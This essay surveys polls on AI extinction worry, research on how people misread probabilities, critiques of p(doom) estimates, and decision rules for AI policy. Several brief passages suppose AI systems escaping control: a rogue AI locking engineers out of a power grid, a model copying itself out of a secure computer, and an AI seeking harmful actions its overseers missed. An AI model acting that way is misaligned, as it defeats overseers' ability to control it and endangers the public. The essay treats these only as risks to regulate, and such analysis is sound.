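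YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so that progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may have heard about it from different people or followed politicians' views. In Politico's poll, the figures reported by Blaze Media add up to 61 per cent of Trump voters and 72 per cent of Harris voters who see at least a moderate risk, although Blaze Media stresses how closely the two sides agree.

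People also worry more about other threats. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 per cent named nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

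Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone's worry about AI is insincere, because one person's use makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives. SmarterArticles calls it odd that people say AI may destroy them and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the Yahoo News survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users called the tools at least somewhat helpful.

### Worry about AI and trust in the people who warn of it

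About half of Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival even though they distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views (73 plus 74, minus 100).

The public trusts other institutions little more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about four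 in ten trusted neither party to handle AI.

The pollsters did not ask whether people believe a figure such as Hubinger's, or whether they would trust it more from a professor than from an employee of Anthropic, so these polls don't measure distrust of the probabilities themselves. Low trust in executives is not a substitute for that measurement. Some of the 17 per cent who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity presumably distrust Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" because it sounds too low.

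There is better evidence on how people take in probabilities in general, though most of it concerns weather, medicine and elections.

### Thirty per cent of what?

In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten days with weather conditions like tomorrow's. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in all four European cities rated it the least appropriate of the three meanings offered. They preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, followed by the interpretation that it would rain over 30 per cent of the area.

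People heard the number correctly but had to guess what it was a percentage of. Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that a drug carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have them, but some patients thought they would have problems in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters.

Forecasts about AI invite a similar mistake. "A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" sounds much like "AI kills 10 per cent of everyone", which is close to an outcome that forecasting tournaments also ask about. Nobody seems to have tested how often people confuse the two. In a study of election forecasts, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people either a candidate's expected share of the vote or the candidate's chance of winning. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain of the result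 and confused many of them, some of whom mistook it for a share of the vote. That mistake can be large, because a candidate expected to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

The usual remedy is to replace the percentage with a count of cases, which tells the listener what the number is a share of. But a count also changes how frightening the risk feels. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21 per cent refused when told that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, and 41 per cent refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. The second wording describes the same risk but makes the violent patients easier to picture.

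Extinction has no similar cases to count, so a communicator has to invent some, such as an urn with ten red balls in a hundred, or a hundred imaginary Earths with everybody dying on ten of them. Both correctly express a credence of 10 per cent, but based on Slovic's evidence, the Earths would probably frighten people more.

People can also understand a probability and still draw too strong a conclusion from it. A columnist in The Irish Times joked that there was no point in paying into a pension if AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the chance were just over 10 per cent, there would still be a nearly 90 per cent chance that AI would not kill the saver, who might still need the pension.

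### When 50 per cent means "I don't know"

Speakers can cause confusion too. In surveys that ask for probabilities, many people often answer exactly 50%, and far fewer choose numbers just above or below it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of these people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Fewer people answered 50% when they marked their answer on a scale instead of thinking up a number.

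The spike of answers at 50 per cent can badly distort an average when the event is rare. In a large American survey, teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at nearly one in five on average, when their real risk was below one in a thousand. Many had answered 50 per cent.

Suppose 80 out of 100 people believe that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance, and the other 20 say "fifty-fifty" because they don't know. The average answer is 10.8 per cent, although nobody thinks the risk is near 10 per cent. The median is 1 per cent.

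Public figures may do the same. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* mentions a chief strategist at an investment research firm who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by the middle of the century. Viewers would naturally take this as an estimate of the probability. The strategist may have had one, but someone who had never worked one out could have said the same thing. Alexander's argument that total ignorance calls for 50 per cent removes the difference between an estimate and not knowing, which is another reason to dislike it. A reporter could find out which was meant by asking, "Do you think it's about as likely as not, or are you unsure?"

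### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may leave out their doubts for fear that nobody will listen to someone who sounds unsure. Experiments suggest that this fear is mostly misplaced, though it matters how they express doubt.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one run on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as one for unemployment or migration, on its own, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from the verbal statements, while numerical ranges reduced trust little.

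Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied advice about the future, which is closer to the case of AI. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice before predicting uncertain events such as the results of sports matches. They thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from speaking with confidence but not from pretending to be certain.

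On this evidence, Hinton loses more trust by calling such estimates "a wild guess" than he would by giving 10 to 20 per cent without comment. But it is probably more important for listeners to know that the estimate is a guess than to hear the figure. Giving a wide range, such as "somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent", roughly as Carlsmith did, might lose less trust, since it tells people that the figure is rough without dismissing it as a guess.

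But these experiments used measured figures, or matches that would soon have a result. Nobody has shown that people would be as forgiving of a range for the probability of extinction, where the top may be dozens of times the bottom. Precise numbers can also mislead. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2014 that people take a precise number as a sign of a confident speaker. Robins could therefore sound more confident giving 17.42 per cent than "about 15", despite his wide error bars.

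### Why growth looks slower than it is

Forecasts that rest on a trend face another obstacle, which is that people often underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked what it would be in 1979 if nothing intervened. At that rate of growth the answer is about 22,000. Around nine people in ten gave less than half that, and about two in three gave less than a tenth.

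This error can affect people's views on policy, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. In late March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans described the growth of cases as closer to a straight line than to the real curve. In two further experiments they told some participants about the mistake and how to avoid it. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth, which increased their support for social distancing.

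Wording also affects how people judge exponential growth. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimate it less when they hear how long cases take to double than when they hear the daily growth rate. For example, about a thousand infections that grow by 26 per cent a day double every three days and become about a million in a month.

METR's time horizons usually come with a doubling time, so they are already in the easier format. A reader who assumes linear growth would still misjudge the trend badly. Suppose the horizon has just gone from 8 to 16 hours in four months. Adding 8 hours every four months gives 64 hours after two years, while continuing to double gives 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A reader who expects 64 hours will find a forecast of 1,024 absurd.

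A forecast of exponential growth may still be absurd, even though research shows that people often work out the consequences of such growth wrongly. The experiments of Wagenaar and Sagaria had a right answer because the experimenters had decided that growth would continue. Real infections stopped growing exponentially when people stayed at home or became immune, and von Foerster's population forecast failed because it didn't allow for a similar change. The research can't show that AI progress will stay exponential, so a forecaster can't use it to dismiss a sceptic who has done the sums correctly but doubts that exponential growth will continue.

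### Whether the numbers only sound measured

Several of the critics of 2026 thought people were right to be suspicious of these forecasts, and the critics did not see the public's poor arithmetic as the main problem. Some of their reasons bear on whether a forecast is true, and others only on whether to trust the forecaster.

The Cosmos Institute essay belongs mainly to the first group. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. The essay proposes that a probability is useful only if outcomes can correct it in this way, and argues that p(doom) fails the test. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent can point to the other 70 if all goes well, or say that they warned us if it doesn't. The essay compares AI researchers to a room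 of cardiologists whom its author would doubt, because they look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 per cent.

The essay also explains why laboratory findings don't make the estimate reliable. During the pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospital admissions into models that predicted deaths, then compared the predictions with actual deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its users in a test, but no tested model connects that measurement to extinction. A forecaster who swaps one route to disaster for another can move from 5 to 7.5 per cent without contradicting any observation.

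Harford makes a lighter version of the complaint. He compares many predictions to snack food, enjoyable but not very nourishing, and wonders whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

Much of this is right, and the lack of a tested link between laboratory results and extinction is a real gap. But the criterion rules out LeCun's 0.01 per cent as well. A patient whose cardiologists disagreed that widely would also be unwise to ignore the risk. The disagreement shows that most of the doctors are badly wrong, but not which ones.

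People would still make the judgement without numbers, but words communicate it worse. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, and that many still did when they had the official definitions. If Hubinger had written that extinction within a decade was "a real possibility", his readers could have disagreed about his meaning as widely as Kent's analysts did.

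The essay proposes that researchers make claims that could be proved wrong, such as that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive, and then try to refute them. Most defenders of p(doom) would welcome that, but would add that someone must still judge what the results imply about how likely catastrophe is, and that stating a number at least opens that judgment to criticism.

### Prediction as publicity

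Other critics ask what the forecaster stands to gain. Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings may be "a marketing strategy, at least in part", and she urges people to be wary of companies that sell protection against a risk while adding to it. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Interia reports that some commentators did not believe Coxon when he said his post was not marketing.

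Harford retells a story from Véliz's book about the court astrologer of Louis XI of France. The astrologer had correctly predicted a lady's death, and the king, alarmed, decided to have him killed. But first the king asked the astrologer when he would die. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him.

The king almost certainly knew why the astrologer said this, but he couldn't infer from the motive when either of them would die. Similarly, evidence that a company gains from a warning makes the warning weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a listener begins with a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe. If insiders are three times as likely to sound the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, an alarm raises her probability to about 3 per cent. If they would sound it for publicity in either case, the likelihood ratio is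 1 and her probability stays at 1 per cent. It should fall below that only if insiders are more likely to warn of danger when there is none.

The marketing theory also fits Coxon and Hinton less well than some other speakers, because Coxon had resigned and Hinton had left Google before he began to warn the public. A company that frightens people may also get rules it doesn't want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. A company might still accept such rules, especially if it expected them to hurt its rivals more.

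A reassuring forecast can serve an interest too, so anyone who discounts Hubinger's figure because of his employer should also discount the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's because of his investments. The Cosmos Institute essay lists Andreessen's p(doom) as zero, a figure it calls logically impossible to justify. Birnbaum writes that Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the AI billionaires who have put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation.

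Véliz also worries that fear makes people hand power to whoever promises safety. The polls give her argument limited support so far. Frightened Americans seem to want someone to restrain AI companies, but they show little sign of trusting those companies, the government or either party more than before.

### Whether the worry belongs to one small culture

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, thinks putting odds on extinction is a Silicon Valley habit. He pictures AI researchers introducing themselves as "under 10%" or "over 10%" guys. He likens the practice to a late-night dormitory argument, and to venture capital, where investors back ten wild plans because one might make a fortune.

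Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues had made a more scholarly case in 2024, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and existential risk had merged into one community, where recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer may read the community's forum, take its career advice, enter a competition its members judge and then answer a survey as an expert.

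Ahmed and colleagues' findings are a reason to give the community's consensus less weight and examine its arguments directly, because people who learned their views from the same few essays are not independent judges. The findings don't show that the essays are wrong. Every specialist field recruits people who find its questions important, and climate scientists also share journals, conferences and funders. But climate scientists also have many measurements that an outsider can check.

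Marshall's essay has a better objection, taken from the AI critic Gary Marcus, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to begin. Each route to extinction passes through a field such as virology or power grid operation, and someone who understands neural networks may know nothing about it. This bears directly on whether the forecast is true, because a virologist might see an obstacle that a programmer has missed. The reply is that a virologist may not know what a superintelligent AI could do about the obstacle, so a good estimate needs both kinds of knowledge.

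There is also some evidence that people outside technology share the worry. In an earlier YouGov survey, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. That industry is much larger than the AI safety community, so the comparison doesn't refute Marshall's charge against the community. But many people outside the community share its fear, even if they don't share its probability estimates.

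Marshall warns against dismissing concern about AI as a scare. He thinks it is clear that developers are rapidly building systems that do things their makers did not intend. He also writes, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, that majority opinion is not a good guide to reality on this question.

### Why the people who warn keep building

Many people distrust those who warn that AI could cause extinction but keep building it. They reason that anyone who believed AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would surely stop, so these builders must either not believe the number or be reckless.

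A third possibility is that an engineer believes her own forecast and still thinks that staying saves lives. She might put the risk at 10 per cent if her company stays in the lead and 12 per cent if it withdraws and a less careful rival takes over (both figures are invented). Her reasoning may be self-serving, since it lets her keep her job, and if every rival reasons the same way, none of them will stop. But it is consistent, so we can infer little from her staying about whether she believes her own number.

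Véliz suggests that executives may also believe their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. She compares them to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled mostly with other people's money. If she is right, the public has good reason to object to these people making the decision, but the objection would apply equally if the risk were 10 per cent or one in a thousand.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

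One complaint is that these forecasts distract people from other dangers. Marshall writes that all other harms seem minor once people think about AI in terms of extinction. He would rather they considered something like a rogue AI locking engineers out of the Pacific Northwest's power grid. Harford adds that AI may also be distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a benefit, or as a cause of harm today, such as biased decisions. They then rated their concern about various risks.

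The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more. Concern about present harms started high enough to have plenty of room to fall, and if the headlines had greatly distracted people from those harms, a sample this size would have shown it.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of heavy coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines. Newspapers also have limited space and parliaments limited time, and an experiment on readers can't show what editors and legislators drop to make room for extinction. Finding out would require comparing what newspapers printed and committees discussed before and after September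 2026.

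## From a disputed probability to a decision

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait for forecasters to agree. The simplest way to use a disputed estimate is to multiply it by the eight billion lives at stake.

The table does this for two policies with invented costs and effects. The first requires AI companies to let outside evaluators test their most capable models, which costs $20 billion over ten years and removes a tenth of the risk. The second is a ten-year pause in building such models, which costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk.

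| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths | Outside evaluation, cost per life saved | Pause, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $250,000 | $25 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

American regulators usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. By that standard, outside evaluation and the pause are both worth their cost at a probability of 1 per cent, only outside evaluation is at 0.01 per cent, and neither is at one in a million. What a government should do therefore depends on which estimate it accepts, and the highest is 10,000 times the lowest.

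This changes if one also counts the people who would never be born. If there would be a thousand future people for everyone alive today, each policy's cost per life falls about a thousandfold, and both policies pass even at a probability of one in a million. With enough future people, any policy that lowers the risk at all is worth almost any price, so it hardly matters whose probability is right.

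A p(doom) alone can't supply the last two columns, because they depend on how much each policy changes the risk. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that the baseline is easy to define for an asteroid, since it is what happens if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. So a forecaster's estimate of 1 per cent may already assume that somebody will test the models.

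### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss from believing. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the claim that extinction is so bad that preventing it should always come first.

If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so the size of the probability stops mattering. The calculation also can't rank policies that might avert such a loss. A pause in AI development might prevent extinction by AI, but faster progress might produce the medicine that stops a deadly plague. If each has some chance of averting an infinite loss, both have infinite expected value. Large finite stakes cause a similar problem, because a promised reward can always be made large enough to outweigh doubts that it will be delivered.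 In a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him such a reward.

People who worry about AI usually reply that 1 to 10 per cent is not a tiny probability. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about 1 per cent, and people don't regard wearing a seat belt as a Pascalian gamble. The philosopher Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that it is unreasonable to think the danger is negligible, and also unreasonable to think we should ignore it if it isn't. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he argued that society should spend something on global catastrophes unless it can rule out a probability above roughly one in a million. If the probability were one in a million, and counting only people alive today, removing the risk completely would be worth about $80 billion (8,000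 expected deaths at $10 million each), which would pay for a great deal of research but not for a pause.

This addresses the complaint about tiny probabilities but not the one about evidence. Replacing one in a billion with 5 per cent does not escape Pascal's wager if nothing supports the 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1 per cent risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development. They therefore think it would be "incredibly unwise" to act on a figure with no method behind it.

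### What a government owes the people it restricts

Their argument from legitimacy, that the state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs they can reasonably reject, adds a political reason. Somebody who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because readers are free to ignore them, as citizens are not with a law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who restrict people because of a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them. The explanation matters more when the restriction burdens only a few people, as with a ban on releasing AI models openly.

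Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the burden of evidence falls only on people who cite a high risk to justify restrictions. Those people must defend their estimates, including against the suspicion that worried people dominate the surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. If somebody did, Narayanan and Kapoor would demand the same scrutiny of those estimates.

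Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials take in the numbers. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

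Hickman replies that people who reject numbers still rely on estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, but Hickman asks by how much. As an example of a useful forecast, she cites Metaculus's on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined estimate was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 45 per cent in late January, then jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, news outlets told readers that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, that an attack was a "distinct possibility", and that it would not happen.

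That invasion was a unique event in much the same sense as extinction would be, and officials could have used the forecast. But the forecasters could follow troop movements daily, and everyone learned the outcome within weeks. The example therefore supports assigning probabilities to unique events in general more than it supports any figure for extinction.

Hickman has a second argument that doesn't need the figure to be accurate. She imagines one person who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. They discuss a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives it a 1 per cent chance and would become far more worried if it happened. The second gives it 80 per cent and would move only to 10.2 per cent. From this an official learns which event would bring the two closer together, and so what to watch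 for. (Hickman has the first person move to one in a thousand, which can't be right. A 1 per cent chance of ending up there already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the starting figure. A rise to one in 100,000 would be consistent, and it is also the tenfold increase that she mentions.)

A reader objected to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. The reader accepted their call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A government that does nothing also relies on an estimate of the risk, and Alexander made a similar point against Cowen in Astral Codex Ten.

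Part of the argument from legitimacy still holds. A government might owe people a justification for its restrictions even when doing nothing is just as uncertain. But the argument assumes that building AI is a freedom that needs no justification. People who live beside a proposed fireworks factory could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and they would expect officials to justify letting it open. If AI endangers people who never agreed to the risk, they can likewise demand that officials justify letting it be built.

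### Belief, probability and plausibility

Some of the trouble may come from asking experts for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking for two more. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

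- The belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one side that has one.
- The probability is 1/3 if you judge by the sides you have seen.
- The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have no star.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

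belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two experts who both tell a minister "25 per cent" could mean very different things.

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is still a matter of chance, like the roll of a die with known sides. The second has very little evidence, and it favors no catastrophe by three to one. A minister might ask the first about safeguards and pay the second to do research.

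Lohn also applies this to the dispute between sceptics and worried experts that Rosenberg and colleagues organised. Before the discussions, the sceptics' median probability was 0.1 per cent and the worried group's was 25 per cent. The two groups could have reached those figures with the same belief in catastrophe, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. In that case they would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody asked them for these numbers, so this is only a possibility.

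Oddly, the formula for probability leaves out ignorance. An expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], gets a probability of 100 per cent. Other users of this mathematics divide the ignorance equally between the outcomes. This leaves the first expert in the table at 25 per cent but moves the second to 49.9 per cent, which is no better justified than Alexander's 50 per cent.

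Conflict between experts causes more serious problems. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident in catastrophe. An analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 per cent are evidence against catastrophe or just ignorance, and then choose a rule for combining the two views. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the chance that both experts point to catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3 per cent, and the chance that both point to safety is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent. In the other 29 per cent they contradict each other. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards them and scales up what is left, so 3 per cent becomes 3/71, or about 4 per cent. Both rules assume that the experts are independent. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging, suits experts who have read the same evidence.

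| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Ignorance | Yager or Dempster | 32% | 100% |

The same two experts can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 per cent sure of concussion. Each allows 1 per cent for a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it a belief of 100 per cent.

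Lohn calls the variety of answers an important shortcoming, and he agrees that officials should be as sceptical of experts' beliefs as of their probabilities. He recommends the method mainly for communication. Asking his two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against, takes almost no effort and seems worthwhile even if nobody does the arithmetic. He expects high plausibility to encourage stricter policies. But plausibility is high for anything that nobody has investigated, including an alien invasion, so it is a better reason to investigate than to restrict.

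### Imagining disasters and pricing them

All these methods need somebody to describe the disaster first. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is the weakest part of AI risk analysis. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a drug causes it. With AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and they tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

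One proposal is to split the work between an agency and a separate community of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and the underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency then adds the result to its estimate for events that have already happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts on another story.

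The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. It specified the street corner and the wind, and asked what the insurers would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

Suppose a story describes an attack on a power grid that would do $500 billion of damage, and the underwriters expect one every thousand years. It adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who waits for events to happen, and who had only a one in five chance of thinking of this one, would on average leave out $400 million of that. (All these figures are invented.)

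Separating the two jobs should also restrain exaggeration. People who write a vivid disaster scenario are badly placed to judge how likely it is, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters showed with the invasion of Poland. Underwriters who didn't write it can decide that it will almost never happen. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can make the exaggeration worse. Carpenter and colleagues show that one inflated estimate could then push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology.

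Their mathematics doesn't establish that underwriters would be calm and accurate. In the favourable case, they assume that underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity gets bigger, which a sceptic would want them to prove. The Treasury's exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the Treasury asks insurers mainly for the size of the loss, not the chance of the attack. With extinction, the loss is obvious and the whole dispute is about the chance, for which underwriters have no more claims data than anyone else.

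The proposal looks more useful for disasters short of extinction, and for finding ways to prevent them. A good story includes a point at which somebody could have stopped the disaster. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for help with a chemical weapon, and monitoring could alert the police at that stage. Publishing the stories is risky, because criminals might learn from them, as might an AI system looking for harmful actions that its overseers haven't considered. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private.

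### Acting without an agreed probability

Other methods try to reach a decision while the probability is still in dispute. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed one of them, robust decision-making, for problems such as water supply in a changing climate. It suits what analysts call deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the outcomes, the right model or the probabilities. A water company using the method simulates each of its plans in thousands of possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them. The company also studies the futures in which that plan fails, so that it can watch for them and change the plan.

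How we measure a policy's performance matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two models of AI, one in which it can't cause extinction and one in which the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. The table values a life at $10 million and gives each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy in the same model.

| Policy | Regret if there is no danger | Regret if the risk is 1% |
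|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | $390 trillion |
| Outside evaluation | $0.02 trillion | $310 trillion |
| Pause | $10 trillion | none |

Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose the pause, since its worst case is $10 trillion. Someone who instead requires a policy to cost under $100 billion if the danger is imaginary, and to remove at least a tenth of the danger if it is real, will choose outside evaluation, the only policy that meets both thresholds. Neither method requires a probability for each model, but an analyst still has to decide which models to include, and adding one with an extreme loss can determine the choice by itself, much as in Pascal's wager.

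Precaution comes in a mild and a strong form. In the mild form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Few people would object to this, though someone still has to estimate which measures are cost-effective. The strong form forbids an activity until people know it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, because forbidding something is dangerous too. A pause on AI, for example, could delay medicines or leave the lead to a developer who ignores the pause. Carpenter and colleagues likewise warn that imagining a horrific outcome shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive rule, and that anyone who imagines the worst case should also imagine how people would respond to it.

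A third approach is to make the developer prove that a product is safe. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. The year before, a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. This approach puts the burden of uncertainty on whoever profits from the product and can best afford to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule does the reverse, requiring people who want restrictions to prove the danger. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, so choosing who bears it largely decides the dispute.

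Drug companies can meet their burden of proof because they can run trials on thousands of patients and regulators know which injuries to look for. An AI developer would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to support the claim that the chance per release is below one in 10,000. A law that required such proof would amount to a ban. A workable law would have to require something developers can show, such as that a model can't copy itself out of a secure computer even with testers' help.

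### One law under each rule

The table applies each rule to mandatory outside evaluation and, for comparison, to the pause. It keeps the invented costs and effects used above.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, people alive today | yes at 1% or 0.01%, no at 1 in a million | yes only at 1% |
| Expected loss, a thousand times as many future people | yes at all three | yes at all three |
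| Legitimacy | yes, if harms already seen justify it | no |
| Thresholds for cost and benefit | yes | no |
| Smallest worst regret | better than nothing | yes |
| Mild precaution | yes, if cost-effective | only if cost-effective |
| Strong precaution | not enough | yes, unless the pause is itself dangerous |
| Burden of proof on developers | yes, with a standard to meet | in effect, if nobody can meet the standard |

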